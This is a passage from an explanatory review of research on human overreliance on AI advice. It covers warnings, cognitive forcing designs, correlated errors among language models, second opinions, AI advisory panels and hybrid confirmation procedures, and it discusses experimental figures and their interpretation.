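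The difficulty of the task may explain much of the contrast with Vicente and Matute's second experiment. In the tissue task, anyone who doubted the AI could look at the picture and see the answer. In Peters and Scharlau's tasks, people working alone had an average d′ of 0.95, or about 68% correct, so those who doubted the AI often couldn't work out the right answer themselves. If so, a warning helps mainly when checking is quick and the user is good at it. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the warning in Vicente and Matute's third experiment had little effect on the same easy task.

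### Learning from the AI's failures

People might take errors more seriously if they experience them. Automation researchers tried this well before chatbots existed, partly because telling operators that a system could fail had not clearly protected them. Skitka's students, for example, knew their flight aid was fallible and followed it anyway. Vicente and Matute describe later studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the start were less inclined to follow its advice. The drawback is that people who see an algorithm make mistakes tend to avoid it even when they would do better to use it, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described in 2015 as algorithm aversion. Vicente and Matute kept the AI's errors out of the first ten samples so that this effect wouldn't distort their results.

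Peters and Scharlau built a run of failures into their experiment. The AI's advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then fell in stages to 45%, and finally returned to 90%. They expected people to do better in the last phase than in the first because they had seen so many errors. They did not: average d′ was 2.0 in both. (The paper's abstract reports that trust rose after the errors, but the results section and the research centre's summary report that it fell.)

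Seeing an AI fail may teach people how often it is wrong without teaching them to recognise when it is wrong. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated afterwards that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. Yet they followed its wrong advice more than any other group. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the people who became more discriminating about the AI's advice received immediate feedback as well as rewards. Peters and Scharlau mention such feedback only for the practice trials.

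Ordinary experience with AI usually provides even less feedback. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted generative AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand their coursework and less critical thinking. Prior experience with generative AI did not protect them from this disengagement. Students who were keen on technology, comfortable with risk and confident with computers were more prone to it.

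The survey is correlational, so it can't show that AI caused the disengagement. Students who already cared less about understanding their coursework may have been quicker to hand it to a chatbot. The survey also relied on students' descriptions of their own habits, which can be a poor guide to behaviour. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking did not predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did.

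Knowing more about AI may even make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people with greater AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than others did. Knowledge of the subject they are using AI for seems more useful. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that undergraduates who knew more about programming were better at accepting helpful AI suggestions and rejecting misleading ones. Both findings are also correlations, but the second makes sense because a student who can read code can check what the AI suggests.

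### Lessons from inoculation against misinformation

Research on misinformation offers much more evidence about teaching scepticism. Inoculation, also called prebunking, teaches people about manipulation tactics before they encounter them. A game or short video might show how emotional language or conspiracy theories make a false story persuasive, and explain what is wrong with it.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Inoculation games and videos both made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more inclined to doubt news in general. Trainers want the same outcome for AI advice, but no study of AI literacy has approached this scale.

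Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. According to Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation*, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed a smaller set of inoculation studies in 2023 and found that people became more sceptical of all news but no better at telling true from false. Hoes and colleagues found the same in an independent experiment in 2024. Simchon and colleagues had far more data, but all 33 of their experiments came from one extended research group. If those experiments share a flaw, such as false stories that are unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more of them doesn't remove it. Stafford thinks the meta-analysis strengthens the case for inoculation but leaves room for doubt.

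Results from research on misinformation are mixed. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that a lesson on judging accuracy made people slightly better (by 0.11 standard deviations) at identifying false claims in favour of delaying climate action, without making them more suspicious of true statements. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people in Britain real misinformation in a simulated social media feed, and those who had been inoculated engaged with it less. But Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, point out that recognising a tactic in a test is different from noticing it while scrolling. There is also little evidence about how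 long the benefit lasts, because 35 of the 42 studies combined in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* measured it immediately.

Even if Simchon and colleagues are right about news, their result may not apply to conversations with AI. Inoculation teaches people to recognise signs of manipulation, and most AI errors have none. People in these experiments also judge stories they are given, whereas chatbot users have asked for the answer. Unlike a headline, a chatbot can reply fluently to a user's objections. A user who correctly doubts its answer also still needs a better one, whereas a reader can ignore a dubious news story. Inoculation is therefore more likely to help against a chatbot set up to manipulate people than against an ordinary mistake in a tax calculation.

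## Cognitive forcing: making users think before they accept AI advice

Someone who has taken a course on AI errors still has to remember it when an AI answer appears. Cognitive forcing removes that need by building an interruption into the tool at the moment of decision, but it can't guarantee that the user will think about the answer.

### From diagnostic time-outs to AI tools

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine. Doctors who miss a diagnosis often know enough to make it, but they settle too early on a first impression or put the evidence together badly. To prevent this, a hospital might require them to go through a checklist, rule out a named alternative, or take a diagnostic time-out (a short pause to reconsider the case) before they commit to a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies in which such interruptions improved diagnosis more than teaching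 doctors about errors of judgment did, and proposes adding them to AI tools.

Designers have since tried five main versions:

- **Answer first, revise later.** The user commits to an answer, then sees the AI's and can change it. Earlier research had found that people decided better this way than when they saw the AI's answer at the start.
- **A delay.** The tool holds back its advice for half a minute or so, in the hope that the user will form an opinion while waiting.
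- **Advice on request.** The user sees nothing until pressing a button. People sometimes resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea, and someone who has asked for advice may read it more carefully.
- **A partial explanation.** The tool suggests an answer but gives only some of the reasoning, so the user has to work out the rest.
- **A question in place of an answer.** Instead of calling an argument invalid, for example, the tool asks whether the conclusion follows.

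The main evidence for phrasing AI advice as questions is an experiment by Danry and colleagues, which *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises. People judged arguments better when the AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it explained the assessment or gave no feedback.

### The meal-planning experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested delaying the AI's advice, showing it only on request and having people answer before seeing it. The 199 participants were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options, then a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour from another ten or so.

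A simulated AI recommended ingredient swaps and was right on 75% of the questions. When it was wrong, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and recommended replacing the one with the next most, which was always a low-carbohydrate food.

For comparison, some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's recommendation immediately, along with the ingredients it had recognised and estimates of how much carbohydrate each replacement would cut and how similar it would taste. One version of this display also showed the AI's confidence as a number whenever it was low. Each participant used two of the designs and answered 12 scored questions with each, three of which came with wrong advice.

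The table groups the two displays with immediate explanations together, and the three forcing designs together, because the designs within each group did not differ significantly.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
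| Chose some other wrong ingredient | | 27% | 26% |
| Made the best swap, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best swap, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing clearly helped when the AI was wrong. It reduced acceptance of the wrong ingredient by 16 percentage points and hardly changed other mistakes, so people who stopped following the AI mostly found the right ingredient. But people given forcing still found the right ingredient much less often than people who had no AI.

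The result is weaker when both choices are counted, the ingredient to remove and its replacement. Acceptance of the AI's wrong swap fell only from 30% to 26%, not a significant difference. The claim that forcing reduces overreliance is therefore based on the results for the ingredient to remove.

### Why the total did not change

Cognitive forcing raised accuracy from 8% to 27% on the questions where the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy was only 1 point higher than with immediate explanations. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the improvement on those questions alone should have added almost 5 points. The other 4 points must have been lost on the questions where the AI was right. Accuracy on those questions, calculated from the figures in the table, fell from about 72% to about 67%.

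In general, if *a* is the AI's accuracy, *G* the gain on questions where it is wrong and *L* the loss on questions where it is right, then

change in overall accuracy = (1 − a)G − aL

Here that gives a net gain of 0.25 × 19 − 0.75 × 5 = 1 point. Because the AI is right 75% of the time, each point lost when it is right cancels three points gained when it is wrong.

Despite the loss, forcing seems to have helped people tell right advice from wrong, as well as making them more sceptical overall. On the same estimates, people given immediate explanations rejected 36% of wrong advice and 28% of right advice, compared with 52% and 33% with forcing. That raises d′, the measure of discrimination from the previous section, from about 0.2 to about 0.5. These figures are rough because the published averages include statistical adjustments and some people with advice on request may never have looked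 at it. Both groups still did much worse than the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI every time.

The experiment also can't show which forcing design is best, or whether any works better than a plain pause. A 30-second wait did not differ detectably from having to answer first, which makes Jessica Hullman's proposal to treat an ordinary interruption as the baseline relevant. Buçinca and colleagues also excluded 49 people who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. This was reasonable data cleaning, but it probably removed some of the least attentive users, whom a forcing design most needs to reach.

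### Why explanations often fail

In the meal experiment, people who were given explanations still followed most of the AI's wrong choices, even though explanations are supposed to help users spot faulty reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely examine each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose instead that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. If reading an explanation takes about as much work as solving the problem, many people will just accept the answer. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance when checking the answer takes much less work than solving the problem.

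They tested this with mazes, in which participants had to work out which of four exits they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted line from the start to the suggested exit. If the exit was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

In the first study, with 340 people, the line made no detectable difference to overreliance on small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) mazes. On 50 by 50 mazes, which take a long time to solve, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a benefit on medium mazes too, so the results only partly matched their theory.

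Further studies varied how hard the explanation was to check. When the AI described its route in words ("left, up, right, up"), people followed wrong advice more often than when it showed the route as a highlighted line and about as often as with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version.

In a study of 114 people, participants also overrelied less when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned 1 cent. They had feedback only during practice, so rewards can evidently help even without feedback after each answer. Shaw and Nave's experiment had left that question open. Money had much less effect in the film trivia experiments, where people couldn't easily check an answer.

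However, mazes are an unusually favourable case, because an unbroken line from the start to an exit proves that the exit is right. Few explanations prove that an answer is right. In the meal experiment, the AI could overlook the rice and still give accurate figures for replacing the carrots. A user could catch the mistake by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph, but that takes most of the effort of answering without the AI.

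*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes a related criticism, arguing that current cognitive forcing designs still explain only the machine's own decision, even when they delay or withhold it. Someone with a different answer in mind gets little help testing it. The paper proposes support built around the hypotheses a decision-maker is considering.

On the effort account, a forcing design makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. A good explanation instead makes the advice easier to check, which is better where possible because it requires less effort from the user. The lawyers with the invented citations, for example, would have gained more from a link to each decision in a legal database than from a paragraph on why the case was relevant.

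Researchers can overestimate how much explanations help if they test them by asking people to predict the AI's answer. This task requires people to pay attention to the AI, so Buçinca and colleagues regard it as a strong form of cognitive forcing in itself. People who only want to make a decision have less reason to read the explanation.

### Later tests of forcing

Partial explanations are a direct test of whether making people work harder improves their judgment. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested them in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. An AI suggested a solution with a partial, full or no explanation.

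People accepted wrong suggestions less often with partial explanations than with none, and least often with full explanations. This fits the effort account better than it fits the case for forcing. If filling in the gaps had made people careful enough to make up for the missing information, partial explanations should have worked at least as well as full ones.

Language models often produce long drafts that a user can't simply mark right or wrong. Many tools now first show a plan listing the steps the AI will take. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts about the plan would help people find its faults. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Each task came with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant extra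 steps.

After a first look at the plan and draft, participants had one of four experiences:

- An assumptions prompt asked what the AI must have assumed in choosing a particular step.
- A what-if prompt asked which step was the most critical and what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group answered both prompts.
- A fourth group just clicked "Proceed".

One participant in a separate set of interviews showed how the assumptions prompt can work. They skimmed the draft at first and weren't sure where to begin. The prompt led them back to a step in the plan, where they noticed that the AI was assuming access to information the task materials didn't contain.

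In the main experiment, overreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt, a significant difference. Neither prompt differed significantly from having no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but this comparison shows only that it did better than the what-if prompt, which may have slightly increased overreliance.

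The paper's adjusted analysis is harder to interpret because it conflicts with the raw figures. In the adjusted analysis, people with the assumptions prompt had less than half the odds of accurate feedback that people without a prompt had, yet their raw accuracy was the highest of any group. People also did better on plans with errors in the adjusted analysis, but worse in the raw figures. One possible explanation is that the analysis mistakenly predicts inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. If so, it would be the paper's best evidence that the assumptions prompt works better than no prompt.

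People rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance, and it took more mental effort than the assumptions prompt. A designer who relied on user ratings would therefore have chosen the combination without good evidence that it worked better.

Cognitive forcing failed most clearly in a study of psychiatric cases. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs with 373 people judging the risk of violence. None reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations, and the failure was most apparent among people low in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking.

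Bias may be especially hard to catch through cognitive forcing. When an AI treats some groups more harshly than others, the pattern shows up only across many cases. A user who stops to think about one patient sees only that patient's recommendation, which can look reasonable and may contain no warning sign even if it is biased.

Changing the advice itself worked better in a similar setting. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended a response, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. The flags didn't make people stop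 and think, but they contained no recommendation to copy.

### User dislike

People often dislike the designs that protect them from overreliance on AI. In the meal experiment, participants rated forcing designs as more complex than immediate explanations (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they trusted and liked least.

That pattern is weaker evidence against forcing than it seems. Average ratings of trust and preference were only slightly lower for forcing, and neither difference was significant. The link between low ratings and good performance is also only a correlation, which differences in trust could explain. People who trust an AI more are likely to rate it higher and follow more of its mistakes, whichever design they use.

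Dislike is also a poor guide to whether something works. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which students preferred passive lessons and thought they learned more from them, but learned more from active ones. A hospital could reasonably require a design that its doctors find tedious if it prevented enough errors.

A company whose customers can leave has less freedom to add this kind of friction, because a safeguard can't protect people who have switched to an easier tool. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, one researcher expects that professionals in medicine and law may tolerate the friction, but that consumers will typically abandon a demanding tool even if it improves their decisions.

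### Unequal benefits

Another objection is that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants in half by need for cognition and concluded that the upper half benefited more. The table shows what each half did when the AI was wrong.

| | High need for cognition, explanation | High need for cognition, forcing | Low need for cognition, explanation | Low need for cognition, forcing |
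|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Accepted the AI's ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |

On this measure, the benefits were fairly similar. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient by 21 points in the upper half and 17 in the lower, and both gains were significant. The halves differed more on the complete swap, where accuracy rose from 2% to 11% in the upper half and from 3% to about 7% in the lower. Only the upper half's gain was significant, but that doesn't establish that the two gains differed.

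People low in need for cognition also accepted less of the AI's wrong advice to begin with. They were more likely to reject it and then make a different wrong choice, so overreliance explained only part of their errors.

Other studies have had mixed results on how much need for cognition matters. De Jong and colleagues found that people high in need for cognition gained more from AI explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no such difference on their largest mazes. Cau (2025) had people use an AI to judge loan applications and found no significant difference in accuracy between those high and low in need for cognition. Unequal benefits are plausible, especially given the psychiatric result, but their size seems to depend on the task.

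One reply is to adapt the design to the user. In the meal experiment, people high in need for cognition trusted and liked forcing designs less than immediate explanations, while people low in it rated the two about equally. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter designs for people who are less inclined to think hard, since they may benefit more and object less. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* likewise treats need for cognition as relevant to what kind of help a system should give.

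### Habituation and alert fatigue

A prompt that works on the first day may later stop working. If an AI is right 95% of the time and its users must stop and think before accepting each answer, 19 of every 20 interruptions come when the advice is correct. Users soon learn that clicking through is usually harmless.

According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, research on computer security warnings has found that people habituate in this way, paying less attention to a warning each time they see it, though changing its appearance slows the decline. A similar problem in medicine is alert fatigue, in which doctors see so many alerts that they stop responding to them properly. *Who Does What?* mentions alert fatigue when discussing research that suggests forcing can even make automation bias worse.

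None of the forcing experiments described here lasted long enough to show whether forcing still works after long use. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes. Ghosh and colleagues found that people answered more assumptions prompts than they had to, which suggests engagement, but they did only five tasks and could earn a bonus for good feedback. Someone who reviews hundreds of plans a year might behave differently.

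Users can also get around most forcing designs. They can spend a compulsory delay reading something else, or type any answer and then switch to the AI's. The form would still record an independent answer, just as staff can tick off a surgical checklist without doing the checks. Interruptions are harder to evade if they stop the user from going ahead. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which security prompts that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision.

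Timing also matters. They describe a brain-imaging study in which people often disregarded security messages that interrupted another task, but disregarded the same messages much less often when they appeared at a quieter moment. An AI tool could, for example, wait until a doctor has finished typing a note before asking about the diagnosis. In their own experiment on manipulative chatbots, requiring a written response to a warning had no detectable benefit over the warning alone.

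### Using friction selectively

Buçinca and colleagues propose reserving the most effective forcing designs for the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. For instance, a tool might interrupt the user only when the AI's confidence is low. This would reduce annoyance and habituation.

In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy by about 19 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 where the AI was right. If those effects held in other cases, forcing would help only where the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time, so a tool would need to use it selectively.

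| Share of cases where the AI is wrong | Change in overall accuracy from forcing |
|---|---|
| 5% | −3.8 points |
| 25% | +1 point |
| 50% | +7 points |

The exact numbers come from one small experiment and wouldn't carry over to a hospital or a law firm. But whenever forcing causes people to reject some correct advice, the same interruption can help in doubtful cases and hurt in routine ones. If wrong answers do much more harm in some cases than in others, a designer should also account for that, and might accept some loss of accuracy to prevent a few disasters.

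Selective friction depends on knowing which answers are doubtful. A prompt based on the AI's own confidence won't appear when the AI is confidently wrong, and those are the errors users most need help with. Users may also come to assume that an answer without a prompt is safe, as Skitka's students missed events that their flight aid failed to announce. A better estimate of which answers are doubtful may have to come from outside the AI that gave the advice, as it did for the traffic lights in the physician trial.

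## Second opinions and independent judgments

A second opinion from another person or AI system can give a user reason to doubt an AI's answer, but it can expose an error only if the second adviser doesn't make the same one. Suppose a lawyer asks one chatbot for a precedent and another to confirm that it exists. If both make the same mistake, the lawyer will still be wrong and will feel more certain than before.

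### How shared errors weaken a second opinion

Take two advisers who are each wrong on a share *p* of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on p² of cases. Usually the overlap is larger, because some cases are hard for everyone and the advisers may have learned from the same sources. At most, they are both wrong on *p* of cases, which happens if they always fail together. The overlap can therefore exceed p² by up to p − p², or p(1 − p). The error correlation, *r*, is the fraction of that possible excess that actually occurs:

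share of cases where both are wrong = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If each adviser is wrong on 20% of cases (p = 0.2), both are wrong on 4% of cases when their errors are independent, but on 12% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5 (r = 0.5). The table gives other consequences for yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match.

| Error correlation (r) | Both wrong | First adviser's errors that the second gets right | Advisers disagree | Answer is right when they agree |
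|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 32% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% | 24% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 16% | 86% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

If two advisers are each right 80% of the time and their errors correlate at r = 0.5, the second contradicts only 40% of the first one's errors. Agreement between them raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to only 86%.

When two equally accurate advisers disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is right half the time, however correlated their errors are. So the user learns that the case is doubtful but not which answer to reject.

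### How often language models make the same mistakes

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured *r*, the correlation between two models' errors, for 15 current models. It averaged 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. At 0.46, two models that are each wrong 20% of the time would both be wrong on about 11% of questions. Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. It lowered *r* from 0.53 to 0.46 on the easier tests and from 0.40 to 0.38 on the harder one.

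All 15 models failed together on about 3% of the questions in each set, though these figures rest on only 16 and 6 questions. No method of choosing among the models' answers can get those questions right. Choosing well is hard even when at least one model has the right answer. On the easier tests, the best single model was right 92.3% of the time and at least one model was right 96.7% of the time, but automatic methods for picking a model for each question captured almost none of the difference.

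When two language models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice would produce a match one third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that two models that were both wrong on Colombian legal questions gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of those questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

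A standard formula from survey statistics converts a correlation into an equivalent number of independent advisers. For *k* advisers with average correlation *r*, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and on two other sets of questions the best single model beat the majority.

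Human judges were more independent in Kohli's data, but the comparison favours them. The correct answer to each question was the one most of 100 human annotators gave, so an error shared by most people would be scored as correct.

Estimates vary with the task. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) found correlations between 0.37 and 0.71 for pairs of models on one difficult question set. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 for three models forecasting events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. (That figure compares the size and direction of errors in probabilities, so it doesn't fit the formula for both being wrong.)

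A second model can still be useful for reviewing work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52% in the problems they found, while reviews by different models overlapped by 37% to 46%. A different model is therefore somewhat more likely to find new problems. But a lawyer checking whether a case exists would do better to search a legal database, which is unlikely to contain a case that a chatbot invented.

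### Showing people a second opinion

The formula describes what a second opinion could reveal, but people may misuse that information. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this in three preregistered experiments. Participants read 20 film reviews and decided whether each was positive or negative. An AI gave its verdict on every review and was right on 15.

In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw another person's verdict on every review. Lu and colleagues had collected these verdicts earlier from people working without the AI. They sorted some of those people into groups that agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

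All three kinds of second opinion reduced overreliance and increased underreliance. With the peers who agreed with the AI most, overreliance fell by about 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by about 6. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, these changes work out to a loss of about 1.6 points in overall accuracy, though Lu and colleagues found no significant change. At those rates, a second opinion on every case would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a third of the time.

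The likely reason is that disagreement doesn't show which adviser is wrong. When the peer contradicted the AI, participants became less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Some of the peers were also poor advisers. A peer who agreed with this AI on only 30% of the reviews could be right on at most 55% of them, barely better than chance. A more accurate second adviser would have contradicted the AI less often when it was right.

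The second experiment, with 516 people, used the same verdicts but told some participants that the verdicts came from another AI. The label made little difference, and accuracy in two of the four groups with second opinions was significantly lower than with the AI's advice alone. Because the "second AI" was really a person, the experiment doesn't show what would happen with two real models, which might make the same errors more often.

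In the third experiment, 336 people saw a second opinion only if they pressed a button. Lu and colleagues hoped people would press it mainly when the AI was wrong. Across all participants, underreliance still rose, and the fall in overreliance was no longer significant. Only 34% to 39% of those with the button ever used it. Those who did were only slightly more likely to press it when the AI was wrong (51%, compared with 47% when it was right, in the group with high-agreement peers).

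Lu and colleagues found an encouraging result in a follow-up analysis of 31 people who asked for at least one opinion from a high-agreement peer. They matched each with a similar person who had no button for requesting second opinions. Overreliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, with no significant rise in underreliance. Accuracy was 73% among those who asked and 69% among their matches, a difference that could be due to chance. Underreliance did rise among 44 people who asked low-agreement peers. Matching on age, education and similar traits also can't rule out that people who ask for second opinions are more careful to begin with.

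### Panels of AI advisers

Adding advisers might resolve disagreements by giving users a majority to follow. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right in exactly 70% of cases. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to see their partner again. They answered before and after reading each AI's prediction and reasons.

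With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Panel size had no significant effect on predictions about reoffending. Five advisers did not significantly improve accuracy over one in any task.

The level of agreement among the advisers mattered more than their number. The table shows what people did when their first answer differed from the majority answer of a three-member panel.

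| Task | Panel | Gave up a wrong answer for the panel's right one | Gave up a right answer for the panel's wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Split 2–1 | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Split 2–1 | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Split 2–1 | 37% | 35% |

When a single AI dissented, people became much more willing to keep a correct answer, but their willingness to keep a wrong one rose by about as much. In every row, people switched at fairly similar rates whether the panel was right or wrong. The dissent made them rely less on the panel without clearly helping them tell good advice from bad. A 3–2 split among five advisers seemed to leave people unsure what to believe, as their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

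Tsuchiya and Baba describe the influence of a unanimous AI panel as pressure to conform. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave an obviously wrong answer on about 37% of trials after everyone else in the room had given it. Some of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority, but on average people rated the pressure between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Most of those who switched probably took the agreement as evidence. That is reasonable with independent advisers, but these AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases.

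Agreement can mislead experts too. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in a tournament. Teams agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then discussed what to submit. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of their two AIs would have scored 77.6%, but nobody could do that in practice.

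These teams abandoned a correct answer for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but the rate rose above 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. Teams that started with a wrong answer failed to adopt a correct one from an AI only 3.9% of the time, but 64.5% of the time when one of the AIs had agreed with their wrong answer. An AI's errors therefore need to differ from the user's as well as from those of the other AIs.

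Overreliance was rare overall, perhaps because the players knew their subject, answered before seeing any advice and could argue with one another. They also improved with practice. When the two AIs disagreed and the team had no answer of its own, the share of cases in which it picked the right AI rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Because there were only nine teams, the figures for particular combinations of answers are rough.

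### Combining judgments without giving advice

In all these experiments, one person had to weigh everybody's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examine a procedure that removes that task. They call it a hybrid confirmation tree, and it works as follows:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case separately.
3. If the two answers match, that answer is final.
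4. If they differ, a second person judges the case without advice, and that answer settles it.

Tools that make users answer before seeing advice also begin with an independent judgment, but they then let the advice change it. Here, nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI. If *h* is the accuracy of each person, *a* is the AI's accuracy and all errors are independent, then

final accuracy = h·a + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)a·h

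The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with them, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it.

When two people and an AI are each right 80% of the time, the procedure is right 89.6% of the time. But if both people are right only 60% of the time, like the user in the first section's table, it is right 74.4% of the time, less than the AI alone. The procedure beats an AI that is right 80% of the time only if each person is right more than two thirds of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, each person must be right more than 81% of the time.

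Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on data from earlier experiments, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding growths in the bowel and spotting faked videos. For each case, they paired up people who had worked without AI, applied the four steps and compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. When the AI's advice came with explanations, the procedure was better in 11 of 16 comparisons. It was worse in three, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people working alone judged correctly only 51% of the time.

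However, the gain comes from cases where the AI was right, not from catching more of its errors. In those cases, which made up 77% of the total, the procedure was about 10 points more accurate than giving people advice. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate.

The reason is what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed:

| | Person with AI advice | Independent tiebreaker |
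|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Sided with the AI when it was wrong | 20% | 53% |

People with advice mostly stuck to their first answer. Tiebreakers had no first answer to defend, so they sided with the AI far more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The two groups were about equally good at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones (d′ was roughly 0.4 for people with advice and 0.5 for tiebreakers). The procedure therefore mainly corrects underreliance. Tiebreakers were right in about 62% of these disputes, about as often as if they had simply followed the AI.

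Tiebreakers accepted more than half of the AI's wrong answers because people and the AI often found the same cases difficult. This overlap also does harm at the third step, because nobody looks at a case again if the first person and the AI make the same mistake.

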